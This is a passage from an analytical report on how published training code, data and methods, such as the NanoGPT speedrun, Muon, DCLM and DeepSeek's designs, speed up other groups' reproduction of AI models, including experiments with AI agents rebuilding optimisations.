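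The table also leaves out groups that tried and failed. If one group out of ten reproduces a result after four months and the other nine never do, the gap is still listed as four months, which greatly understates how long a typical group would need. Raff's record is valuable partly because it includes his failures, which were more than a third of his attempts.

Another difficulty is that developers' reasons for publishing are connected with how soon others will catch up. A developer may release a recipe because it thinks competitors are about to work it out, and the reproduction that follows will look fast even if the release made no difference. Consistent with this, Habibi found that developers are less likely to open a model that is well ahead of its rivals. The bias can also run the other way, because a valuable secret attracts well-funded competitors, as o1 and AlphaFold 3 did, and they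 can reproduce withheld methods quickly too. The dates alone cannot separate these influences from the effect of the published material.

### The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2

Later groups also have better chips, better software and several more years of research. GPT-2 is useful for separating these advantages because people have kept reproducing it since 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, has reproduced it several times with code that he gives away.

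According to Karpathy, OpenAI originally trained GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at a cost of about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May 2024, Karpathy's program llm.c trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). It used eight Nvidia A100 chips and ten billion tokens from FineWeb, a public dataset. Two months later he reproduced the full model, with about 1.6 billion parameters, on eight of the newer H100 chips. That took 24 hours and cost $672 (Morales, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*).

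Karpathy's next project, nanochat, covers every stage from the tokenizer to a chat program in about 8,000 lines of code. Willison (2025) reports that by October 2025, a model trained with it for 12 hours on a machine with eight H100s could slightly outperform GPT-2. Its project page, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), lists the fastest runs that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

| Date | Code | Chips | Hours | Approximate cost |
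|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's own | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 12 | $290 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $48 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 64 between 2019 and July 2024. The hourly price of the machine fell from $256 to $28, a factor of nine, and the number of hours fell by a factor of seven. Neither drop can be attributed to hardware or methods alone. The newer chips were faster as well as cheaper to rent, and Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's account, attributes the gain to computing, software and data without dividing it among them.

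Hardware and software gains are much easier to separate after July 2024, because the machine stays the same. The cost fell by another factor of 14. The lower hourly price, now $24, accounts for a factor of about 1.2, and the drop in training time from 24 hours to about 2 accounts for the remaining factor of 12. Better code, settings and data must explain nearly all of that drop. However, the 2024 run copied GPT-2's size and had only limited testing, while the later runs only had to match GPT-2's score with a model of any design. Comparing nanochat runs with each other is safer, and their training time fell by a factor of about six in under five months. Some of this speedup was easy to get, because nobody had yet tried hard to make the October version fast.

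The individual steps on the project page are smaller. In early February 2026, a slightly larger model and lower-precision arithmetic cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.91. This gain also depends on the hardware, because the H100 has special circuits for such arithmetic. A larger batch size then cut the time to 2.76 hours. In March, switching to ClimbMix, a better dataset that Nvidia had published, cut it to 2.02 hours, a saving of 27 per cent on the same chips.

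Much of the improvement came from other people's published work. Karpathy says that many of the gains up to January originated in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and *nanochat* credits Hugging Face for data. He didn't have to rediscover these methods. His users are also spared from rediscovering his methods, because they choose the number of layers and the program sets the other hyperparameters.

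The costs in the table understate the value of published code to a beginner because they cover only the final training run, not the staff and experiments that came before it. OpenAI had to design GPT-2 and find settings that worked. Karpathy's code replaces most of that project for a beginner, who can rent a machine and, according to his description of llm.c, start training within minutes.

The benefit to developers of large models is harder to judge. If ClimbMix saved the same 27 per cent on the 45-day main run of Olmo 3, the model would be ready 12 days sooner. But a dataset that helps a model reach the level of GPT-2 may do much less for a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a large developer may already have equally good data.

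## Experiments that vary what the reproducer is given

An experimenter can measure how much a published description helps an AI agent rebuild a method by having the agent do it twice, once with the description and once without. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it edit files, run experiments and read the results. It can be restarted with no memory of its first attempt, so only the information it gets changes. The same test doesn't work with people, because anyone who has done the task once already knows how to do it. Agent experiments come closer to a true counterfactual than comparing the dates of different projects, but the agents may not behave like human developers, and the models they train are tiny.

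### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of these experiments use the modded-nanogpt contest, also called the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan runs. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss (prediction error) on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. The starting point was Karpathy's llm.c, which reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants can change almost anything except the training data. Because loss varies between runs, they must submit enough runs to show that their result wasn't luck.

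| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | llm.c |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Several updates to the architecture |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a new feature of the PyTorch library |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batch size |

Record 78, from March 2026, took 85.56 seconds. There were at least four more records by July. In June, the AI company Recursive also claimed a state-of-the-art result for small-model training speed in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

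Nearly every record comes with its full training script, so each contestant can start from the best code so far. The evaluation group METR (2026) traced where the ideas in 77 records came from, using an AI model to help classify them. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so imported ideas account for about 55 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Contestants relied heavily on other people's publications, although they might have found some of the same ideas themselves. They have also become more inventive, as a third of the later records were based on an original idea, compared with only one of the first 20.

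A later study by METR (2026) gives a rough idea of how much work the shared code saves. METR interviewed two prolific contestants, whose answers imply about 16 hours of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. Training time fell by slightly more than half between February 2025, when Jordan re-timed record 21 at 2.997 minutes under new rules, and record 78. That equals about 74 successive 1 per cent improvements, or some 1,200 hours of work. Someone who downloads the latest script avoids most of this work. However, METR calls its labour estimate highly uncertain, and a newcomer who had read about the improvements could rebuild them in less time than it took to discover them.

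Rebuilding them all could still be tedious. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one stretch of the contest. Each saved between half a second and four seconds, and few would justify a paper of their own.

The contest is a poor guide to large models in some respects. Jordan thinks some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger sizes. When he used the October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on one test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5-fold saving is smaller than the gain on the small model, where the same code was more than three times as fast as llm.c.

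### Giving agents a description of the next record

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks based on the first 21 records. In each task, an agent receives the script for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The benchmark excludes one record because that record's whole gain came from a PyTorch upgrade.

The agents worked under six conditions. In one they got no hint. In three they got a single hint: pseudocode (an outline of the program that leaves out the exact syntax), a description in ordinary prose, or a short text in the style of a research paper. In the fifth they got both the pseudocode and the prose description, and in the sixth they got all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

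Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods. The simplest method writes many separate versions of the script and keeps the fastest. Others keep improving the best version so far, and some also try to repair versions that crash. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 19 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 6,840 runs.

The measure of success is the fraction of speed-up recovered:

FSR = (*t*₁ − *t*ₐ) / (*t*₁ − *t*₂)

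where *t*₁ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, *t*₂ that of the next record, and *t*ₐ that of the agent's own script. For example, record 11 took 7.2 minutes and record 12 took 5.03, a difference of 130 seconds. An agent that reduced the time to 6.5 minutes would have saved 42 seconds, so its FSR would be 0.7 / 2.17, or 32 per cent. On this task, agents using OpenAI's o3-mini actually averaged about 10 per cent, which is 13 seconds.

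Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20 per cent across the tasks. The next table shows the results with hints for the search method that did best overall.

| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Prose | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Paper-style text | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
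| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 per cent of the speed-up, depending on the search method, but with the paper-style text it recovered only 12 to 25 per cent. Pseudocode is the closest of the three to real code, so it leaves the agent less to work out. But for DeepSeek-R1, the paper-style text was usually at least as good, so these results don't show that descriptions closer to code are always more useful.

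More information sometimes made the results worse. Adding longer descriptions to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in nine out of ten comparisons. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which did no harm. For the FlexAttention task, the researchers suspected that the models had never seen the new feature, so they supplied a blog post explaining it. Scores fell from 10 to 6 per cent for o3-mini and from 9 to 7 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These agents resemble the groups below Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which are too weak to use what a developer gives them.

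The scores measure how far an agent gets in a fixed number of attempts, not how much time a hint saves. An agent that recovers 20 per cent without a hint might reach 40 per cent after ten times as many attempts, or might never get there. The models may also have seen the speedrun's records during training. If so, the agents given no hints already had some of the information, and the experiment may understate how much a description helps.

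### Access to the code itself

Every agent in the main experiment had the previous record's code, so the hints changed only what agents were told about the next improvement. The condition without hints resembles a case where a developer has published its earlier code but nothing about its latest improvement. It doesn't show what happens when the earlier code is secret too.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to that question, the same team gave o3-mini all three hints but made it build on its own earlier attempts. It recovered about 60 per cent of the gain from the first record to the second. When it continued from its own version of the second record, it recovered only about 20 per cent of the next gain, compared with about 60 per cent when it started from the real one. One step later it recovered nothing. The descriptions were equally detailed each time, so the drop suggests that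 working code was valuable mainly because it kept mistakes from accumulating. The experiment used only one fairly weak model, with three repetitions, and a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes.

PaperBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, withholds the original code. Starace and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, and divided the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21 per cent of them after weighting for importance. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with or studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, against 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The agents did better than the people at first but fell behind later. These scores show that papers alone were often not enough for agents in early 2025. The test doesn't measure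 how much the original code would have helped, because nobody was given it.

### Agents in 2026

Much stronger models have since attempted another version of the speedrun. It counts training steps instead of minutes and lets contestants change only the optimizer and related settings, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the code runs.

In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on the nanogpt speedrun for about two weeks. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 training runs and could read human contestants' submissions. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

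Prime Intellect also tried a version in which every idea had to be new. The agents proposed many ideas but couldn't get any of them to beat the baseline. They still knew about other people's methods but weren't allowed to use them, so this isn't quite the same as keeping the submissions secret. But the result suggests that the agents' success depended on combining and tuning those methods.

Codex's results improved as it got more of other people's work.

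| Stage | Steps needed by Codex |
|---|---|
| First session, before exchanging notes with Claude | 3,296 |
| First session, after exchanging notes | 3,205 |
| Second session, starting from both agents' earlier work | 3,037 |
| Third session, with methods from newer human submissions | 2,950 |

It also had more computing time at each stage, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times across both agents, so other people's work doesn't fully explain the result. Access to the public submissions also didn't ensure that the agents saw new ones, because neither reliably checked for them while working. Claude found Contra-Muon, a human contestant's method that became important to its best result, only because a restart made it look at the submissions again.

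In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described a test of 18 models without internet access. The models were given a baseline script that needed 3,290 steps and told that a better method existed. This resembles a developer announcing a result but withholding the method. To succeed, the models had to cut the number of steps to 2,600, a record that a human contestant had claimed in a submission still under review.

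| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days to reach it | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 still hadn't matched the human result after 8.7 days on one eight-chip machine, so the missing recipe would have saved it more than a week of work. That is a short delay for an outsider who started with only a baseline and the knowledge that something better was possible. These figures are favourable, because Prime Intellect generally started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8 per cent of the gap.

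GPT-5.5 took part in both tests with the same Codex program and did far better in May, when its best result was 284 steps lower than in August. In May it also had much more time, computing power and human help, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the public submissions. The August test was also stricter. The contest accepts the same baseline at 3,250 steps, compared with 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rules.

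The models could also draw on published research without internet access. The winning methods all resembled ones in the literature, which the models had presumably learned during training. Fable 5's success therefore doesn't show that an agent can do without other people's publications, but it suggests that withholding one recipe achieves less when a capable agent already knows most of the techniques in it. Prime Intellect found that even the strongest models produced no fundamentally new method, and that they stood out for how carefully they tested ideas. Models were slightly less creative in a few trial runs with a tool for searching papers than in runs without it.

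Agents have had more trouble improving code that people have already optimised heavily. METR's July study started six agents from record 78 of the original speedrun. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget, the agent would achieve more. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the best models had horizons of up to about $3,000. METR estimates that each 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, so $3,000 would buy little more than 1 per cent. Agents in mid-2026 could therefore recover a good deal of what others already knew but did much less to advance a mature record on their own.

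### Whether agents make released code less valuable

Releasing training software saves other groups less work if an agent can write it from a description. In the earlier worked example, releasing the code makes the model available three months sooner if the data is already public. If agents cut the time for writing the code from four months to one, and for adapting released code from a month to a week, releasing the code saves only half a month, because the group still needs half a month to prepare the public data. If the data isn't public, preparing it takes three months, so releasing the code saves nothing.

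But writing code often costs less than running experiments. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most of METR's agent runs, though METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. A published recipe makes many experiments unnecessary, whereas an agent that writes code quickly still has to wait for its experiments to finish. Codex and Claude tried thousands of variations in the speedrun, where each experiment takes minutes. An agent can't do that for a large model, because even a small test can take days on many chips. Agents will therefore probably reduce the value of released software sooner than the value of tested settings or a record of what failed.

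Agents may also make released code more useful, because they can read and combine more of it than a person has time for. The official history credits four speedrun records partly to AI agents. One came from Dualverse AI's system Station, which found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled program. People had missed this bug for months, and nobody outside the project could have found it without the code.

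How much this helps weaker groups depends on which agents they can use. Fable 5 closed ten times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5. If the best agents are expensive or restricted, a well-funded company may be able to rebuild withheld code in days, and so benefit less from publication, while a university group still needs the release. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, nearly matched Opus 5, so this difference in access may sometimes be small.

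It is reasonable to expect the value of released code to fall for tasks like the speedrun, but there is no good measurement of how fast. The experiments that come closest to a complete comparison use 2025 models, and neither of Prime Intellect's tests gave the same agent the code in one condition and only a description in another. An agent can also rebuild a method from a paper only if the paper is published, and a developer that stops releasing code may stop publishing descriptions too.

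### Varying the data

Researchers can also keep the training code fixed and vary only the data. DataComp-LM (DCLM), published by Li, Fang and colleagues in 2024, is a contest that works this way. It supplies 240 trillion tokens of raw web text, standard training code and a set of 53 tests. Contestants choose a model size between 412 million and 7 billion parameters and select or filter the text. Because the rest of the training is the same, a better score at a given size must come from better data or from chance.

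The team ran 416 experiments of its own and found that the most important step was filtering with a small model trained to recognise good text.

A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this data scored 64 per cent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. That was 6.6 points higher than MAP-Neo, until then the best model with public training data, and training took 40 per cent less computing. On the same chips, that saving would cut a 50-day training run to 30 days. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computing to train as the new model.

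These comparisons are less controlled than the contest because the finished models also differed in their code and settings, so some of the saving may not come from the data. Llama 3 8B is an especially poor benchmark for efficiency. Meta deliberately trained it on far more text than the amount that minimizes the training cost of reaching a given score, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one of the same quality.

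Such comparisons can be misleading, as GPT-2 shows. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained the full-sized model on about 100 billion tokens, while Karpathy matched its score on one test with fewer than 30 billion from FineWeb-Edu. This three- to fourfold difference doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because OpenAI trained its model on the same text many times, and models learn less from repeated text than from new text. Gundlach suspects that better quality alone reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of two to four, and warns that FineWeb-Edu may simply have suited that particular test.

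Karpathy's nanochat uses the average test score from DCLM, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Switching nanochat to the ClimbMix dataset saved 27 per cent of the training time. The switch is therefore similar to a DCLM experiment, but with a newer dataset and a much smaller model. Both compare one public dataset with another, so a group that would otherwise have to collect and filter its own text could save more by using a public dataset.

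## Records of reuse and who gains from them

Developers of open models usually state in their technical reports whose data, methods and code they used. These reports cover much larger models than the speedrun does, and they show what groups chose to reuse when a failed run would have been very expensive. They don't show how much longer the work would have taken without the reused material, because a group that used one public dataset may have had access to another almost as good.

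### Data

EleutherAI's volunteers finished The Pile around December 2020, and much richer organisations later trained on it. Zhang and colleagues report training OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, on eight of The Pile's 22 sources, including patents, film subtitles and Wikipedia. They added the text used to train RoBERTa, an earlier Meta model, and a public archive of Reddit discussions, for about 180 billion tokens in total. They advised later users of The Pile to remove more of its duplicates.

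The American chip maker Cerebras trained the models in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) on its own machines. It used The Pile without removing duplicates, although its researchers believed that removing them could have improved the results. It also reused The Pile's existing split into training and test text and the vocabulary of GPT-2's tokenizer. This public material let Cerebras skip most of the data work.

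Apertus, a Swiss consortium's 70-billion-parameter model from September 2025, relied on public data even more (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and most of its English web text came from versions of FineWeb and DCLM, which other groups had published in 2024. FineWeb-2 supplied text in 1,811 languages. The consortium still had to filter the data for legal and safety reasons. It removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even pages collected years earlier. This eliminated about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest.

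Ready-made data also let the consortium start training before it had settled on a final mixture. Once the run was stable, the consortium chose later mixtures by testing eight candidates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 100 billion tokens each. The 70-billion-parameter model used five mixtures over the course of training. A group that first had to collect its own text would have had to start later or use worse data.

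But it's hard to credit any one dataset with a speed-up. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu both consist of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and the same program selected the educational pages in both. If one had been missing, the consortium could have used more of the other and lost almost no time. If both had been, it would have had to filter the pages itself. It had people who could do that, since members of its core team had built FineWeb-HQ, another filtered version it used. It also lists FineWeb-2 among its own related publications, so Apertus is only partly a case of outsiders reusing data.

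### Muon

The best-documented method to spread from a small public project to very large models is Muon, the optimizer that gave the NanoGPT speedrun its third record in October 2024. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts the whole matrix together. Mathematically, one can break any proposed adjustment *M* into

*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

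where *U* and *V* contain a set of directions and Σ contains the strength of the adjustment in each direction. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. If they were 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become about 1, so the model also learns from the weaker signal. Finding *U* and *V* exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, a procedure known as Newton–Schulz iteration.

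The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried Muon on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model released in February 2025, four months after the speedrun record. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), Moonshot found that Muon needed half as much computing as AdamW. Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2* describes the much larger model of the same name, from July 2025, as a scaled-up Moonlight. In large models, some numbers inside the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, could grow until training became unstable, a problem that had not appeared in the speedrun. Moonshot added a correction called QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters responsible for these numbers when they grow too large.

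Other developers then adopted Muon and changed it to suit their own models. The next table draws on the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Date of report | How the developer adapted Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | Modified a public version of the code, and kept attention stable by normalising its inputs |
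| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Rescaled the adjustments so that its AdamW settings still worked, and normalised the attention inputs instead of using QK-Clip |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | Used QK-Clip, and assigned each matrix to one chip so that several chips didn't repeat the same calculation |

DeepSeek saved work on DeepSeek-V4 by using a published rescaling method. Muon's adjustments normally differ in size from AdamW's, so a developer switching from AdamW to Muon would have to search for new learning rates. Moonshot had published a way to match the sizes, which let DeepSeek reuse the hyperparameters it had already tuned. Arcee, the American start-up that built Trinity Large, instead used a rule of Jordan's that multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs, but never by less than 1. A layer with 3,072 inputs and 12,288 outputs gets twice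 the basic rate. Arcee found that this let it reuse good settings from narrower models in wider ones.

Muon worked better for some companies than for others. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with it partly to luck. Muon needs whole matrices, and older versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM happened to store parameters in a way that left few matrices split between chips. Later versions store them differently. Moonshot's model, Kimi K2, also consists mostly of small matrices, and the company's way of dividing the work already spread them across its chips. A company with a different design would have needed more engineering to get the same benefit.

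The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), models with 30 and 72 billion parameters scored at least as well with Muon as with AdamW, and Muon's advantage grew with batch size. These test scores don't directly confirm that Muon halves the computing needed.

The case for a real speed-up is probably stronger for Muon than for any single dataset. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to replace Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher interviewed for the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), calls the results a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Those failures make it less likely that, without Muon, an equally good optimizer would have appeared a few weeks later.

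But Muon had partial substitutes. The Apertus team used the optimizer AdEMAMix, which some of the team's members helped develop. Together with architecture changes, this improved efficiency by 30 to 40 per cent in small tests. Suppose a run takes 100 days with AdamW, 50 with Muon and 65 with the Apertus changes. For a group that could have used those changes, Muon saves 15 days instead of 50. This comparison is rough, because some of the Apertus gain came from the architecture and could perhaps be combined with Muon.

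### DeepSeek's designs

DeepSeek published the design of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token, so it needs less computing than its size suggests. Moonshot built Moonlight to a similar design two months later. For Kimi K2, Moonshot reduced the number of attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism that work in parallel) to handle long texts more efficiently, and used a smaller share of the experts for each token.

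*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that Korean developers built for their government's "Sovereign AI" project. The model uses a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek developed, and its 64 attention heads follow Moonshot's findings about Kimi K2 from 13 months earlier. Arcee also copied DeepSeek's arrangement of experts, though it made each expert larger for speed, and reused part of DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer unchanged.

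DeepSeek eventually benefited in return from Moonshot's work on Muon. Moonshot had tested Muon on a model similar to DeepSeek-V3, which made the results especially relevant to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-V4 then used Muon for most of its parameters. Followers can thus improve a method and share the improvement with the company that helped them, as the argument for openness predicts. DeepSeek's openness can't be credited with all of this, since Moonshot might otherwise have tested Muon on another design.

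### Code

EleutherAI and Meta both used Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2022. The Apertus team built on it in 2025, which spared them from writing everything themselves but still left them with a lot to adapt. They had to add their own activation function (part of the arithmetic inside each layer), training objective and optimizer. The software also couldn't change data mixtures during a run, so they had to reset its count of used text whenever they switched mixtures.

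Megatron-LM has since added methods developed by others. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes built-in versions of Muon and Moonshot's correction. When Nvidia tested Muon on its chips, the extra arithmetic slowed the rest of the training by about 2 per cent for Kimi K2 and 4 per cent for a smaller Qwen model. A company starting now can therefore use Muon without writing the code for it or losing much speed, whereas Moonshot had to do much more work in early 2025.

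Reinforcement learning has its own public libraries. The DAPO team built its training code on one of them, verl. This is a weak example of reuse by outsiders, because ByteDance started verl and also had researchers on the DAPO team.

### Who is short of what

Chips are the scarcest input for individuals and university groups. A small laboratory can't train a model the size of Apertus however much code is published, but intermediate checkpoints let it do research that would otherwise require a large training run. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, training code and logs. Researchers can start from a checkpoint and change the recipe from there. Comparing five data mixtures for the last fifth of training this way takes as much compute as one complete run instead of five.

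Ai2 says it has already helped outsiders discover unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge in its models. These studies are evidence that research has benefited, though some of the researchers could presumably have used another fully open model, such as the older Pythia series. Ai2 says language models have changed substantially since Pythia came out in 2023, so Pythia would have been a poorer substitute for questions about current designs. Expressing this kind of gain in months makes little sense, because a group that can't afford to train a model would never have done the study without the release.

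Start-ups that rent chips can't afford to waste them. Arcee trained Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Sirovatka and colleagues write that they made stability a priority because they had limited time and computing power. Several techniques they took from other groups' papers serve that purpose. All three Trinity models finished training without a sudden jump in prediction error, while Meta had to restart OPT-175B repeatedly after such jumps. Better published methods probably explain some of this difference, but Arcee also had newer chips and a different kind of model. Early attempts at Trinity Large did become unstable, and Arcee had to work out part of the solution itself.

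Arcee also lost some time on borrowed methods. A published rule for splitting long numbers into groups of three digits took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits, so the team rewrote it. The team tested a published tokenizer method that shortened English text by about 29 per cent, but dropped it after failing to reproduce the reported improvement in the model. A start-up with money can also buy a substitute for a public dataset, as Arcee did from another company, DatologyAI, which selected all the text and generated more than eight trillion tokens of it artificially.

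Publicly funded national projects may have access to a supercomputer but little time to prepare for it. The Apertus project used up to 4,096 chips and had a core team of 17 people, with about 70 other contributors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that their tight schedule kept them from testing more learning rates on the full-size model. Learning rates published by other groups would have been of limited use, because Apertus combined an unusual optimizer with an unusual architecture. The team also tried lower-precision arithmetic, which sped up training by about 26 per cent, but had to abandon it after about 300 billion tokens when the prediction error rose sharply. A tested recipe for a similar model could have helped with both problems.

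Apertus also needed text that companies have less reason to collect. About 40 per cent of its training text was not in English, and FineWeb-2 supplied much of the non-English part. The team made its own fine-tuning examples in Romansh, a minority language in Switzerland. In October 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, announced Apertus 1.5, with image input and better reasoning.

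Well-funded companies behind the frontier, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, have capable engineers and their own data. They most need to know which ideas are worth trying at full size, because a full-size test is expensive even for them. This may explain why DeepSeek's report on a Muon-trained model came out 16 months after Moonshot's results rather than soon after the speedrun. However, DeepSeek could have been testing Muon privately for most of that time. They are also close enough to the leaders for a good method to matter. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

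These companies generally release less than they use. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Moonshot has published the code for its version of Muon and the weights of Kimi K2, but not the whole training pipeline. Anyone who wants to improve on Kimi K2 can therefore copy the optimizer but must find comparable data elsewhere.

### Weak groups or groups with idle chips

A release may help the weakest groups most because they have too few engineers to do the work themselves. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3's code, a saving of two months for EleutherAI and two weeks for Meta, partly support this. It is also possible that a release helps most when a group lacks only knowledge. Cottier's largest estimated saving, about six months, fits this explanation because it went to Google and DeepMind, which had the chips and engineers and learned from GPT-3 that a larger model was worth building.

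Published code helps inexperienced groups more than strong ones, which mainly need to know that a method works. Both also need enough chips before a release can help them train a large model sooner. EleutherAI, for example, never had enough to train a model of GPT-3's size.

Groups with more chips also appear to gain more when the gain is measured in money instead of time. If missing software leaves a project's chips idle for 30 days, the cost depends on how many chips the project has. The table uses the price of two dollars per chip-hour that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, although newer chips cost more.

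| Group | Chips | Chip-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a rented machine | 8 | 5,760 | $11,520 |
| Arcee, for Trinity Large | 2,048 | 1.47 million | $2.9 million |
| Apertus, at its largest | 4,096 | 2.95 million | $5.9 million |

These figures are upper limits because someone who rents a machine by the hour can wait until the software is ready, and a shared supercomputer can run other people's work in the meantime. They are most realistic for a group that has booked a large cluster for fixed dates.

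The groups that gain most from published training code and data are probably those with plenty of chips but little experience of training large models. Cerebras came close to this description in 2023, and some national projects do now. Groups that lack both chips and engineers gain very little when training large models, though they may gain a lot with small ones. No one has measured the time saved for enough groups to test these claims properly.

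Knowledge of how to train models may also be getting less scarce. The French company OVHcloud recently released Olala mini, a seven-billion-parameter model it trained on European supercomputers. In ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, claims that this know-how "has become widely accessible" and that training costs have fallen by a factor of 20 in three years, or about 2.7 a year. If he is right, another published recipe for a small model would save a company like OVHcloud little, because it could use the earlier ones.

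Klaba has a commercial interest in presenting his company as able to build its own models, and the article gives no test scores for Olala mini. He also doesn't say how OVHcloud acquired the knowledge, and hiring could explain it just as well as publications could. His claim is more credible for a seven-billion-parameter model than for one the size of Kimi K2. He justifies the project by saying that OVHcloud can't rely on other companies to keep sharing their models, so the expectation of more secrecy has brought a new developer into the field.

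### What frontier developers take

Frontier developers can easily read everything that other groups publish, and they plausibly use the best of it while keeping their own improvements secret. This is hard to confirm because the evidence for reuse comes from technical reports, and the leading companies no longer publish reports detailed enough to show it. A closed developer could have been using Muon since 2024 without any mention of it in its public documents.

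The clearest documented link is Keller Jordan, who created Muon with others during the speedrun and now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. Muon was already public, so OpenAI didn't need to hire him to get it. But it gained someone who had shown in an open contest that he could improve training, and who presumably knows which of his unsuccessful ideas are worth trying again. His move shows how public work can benefit a leading company through recruitment, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its models with Muon.

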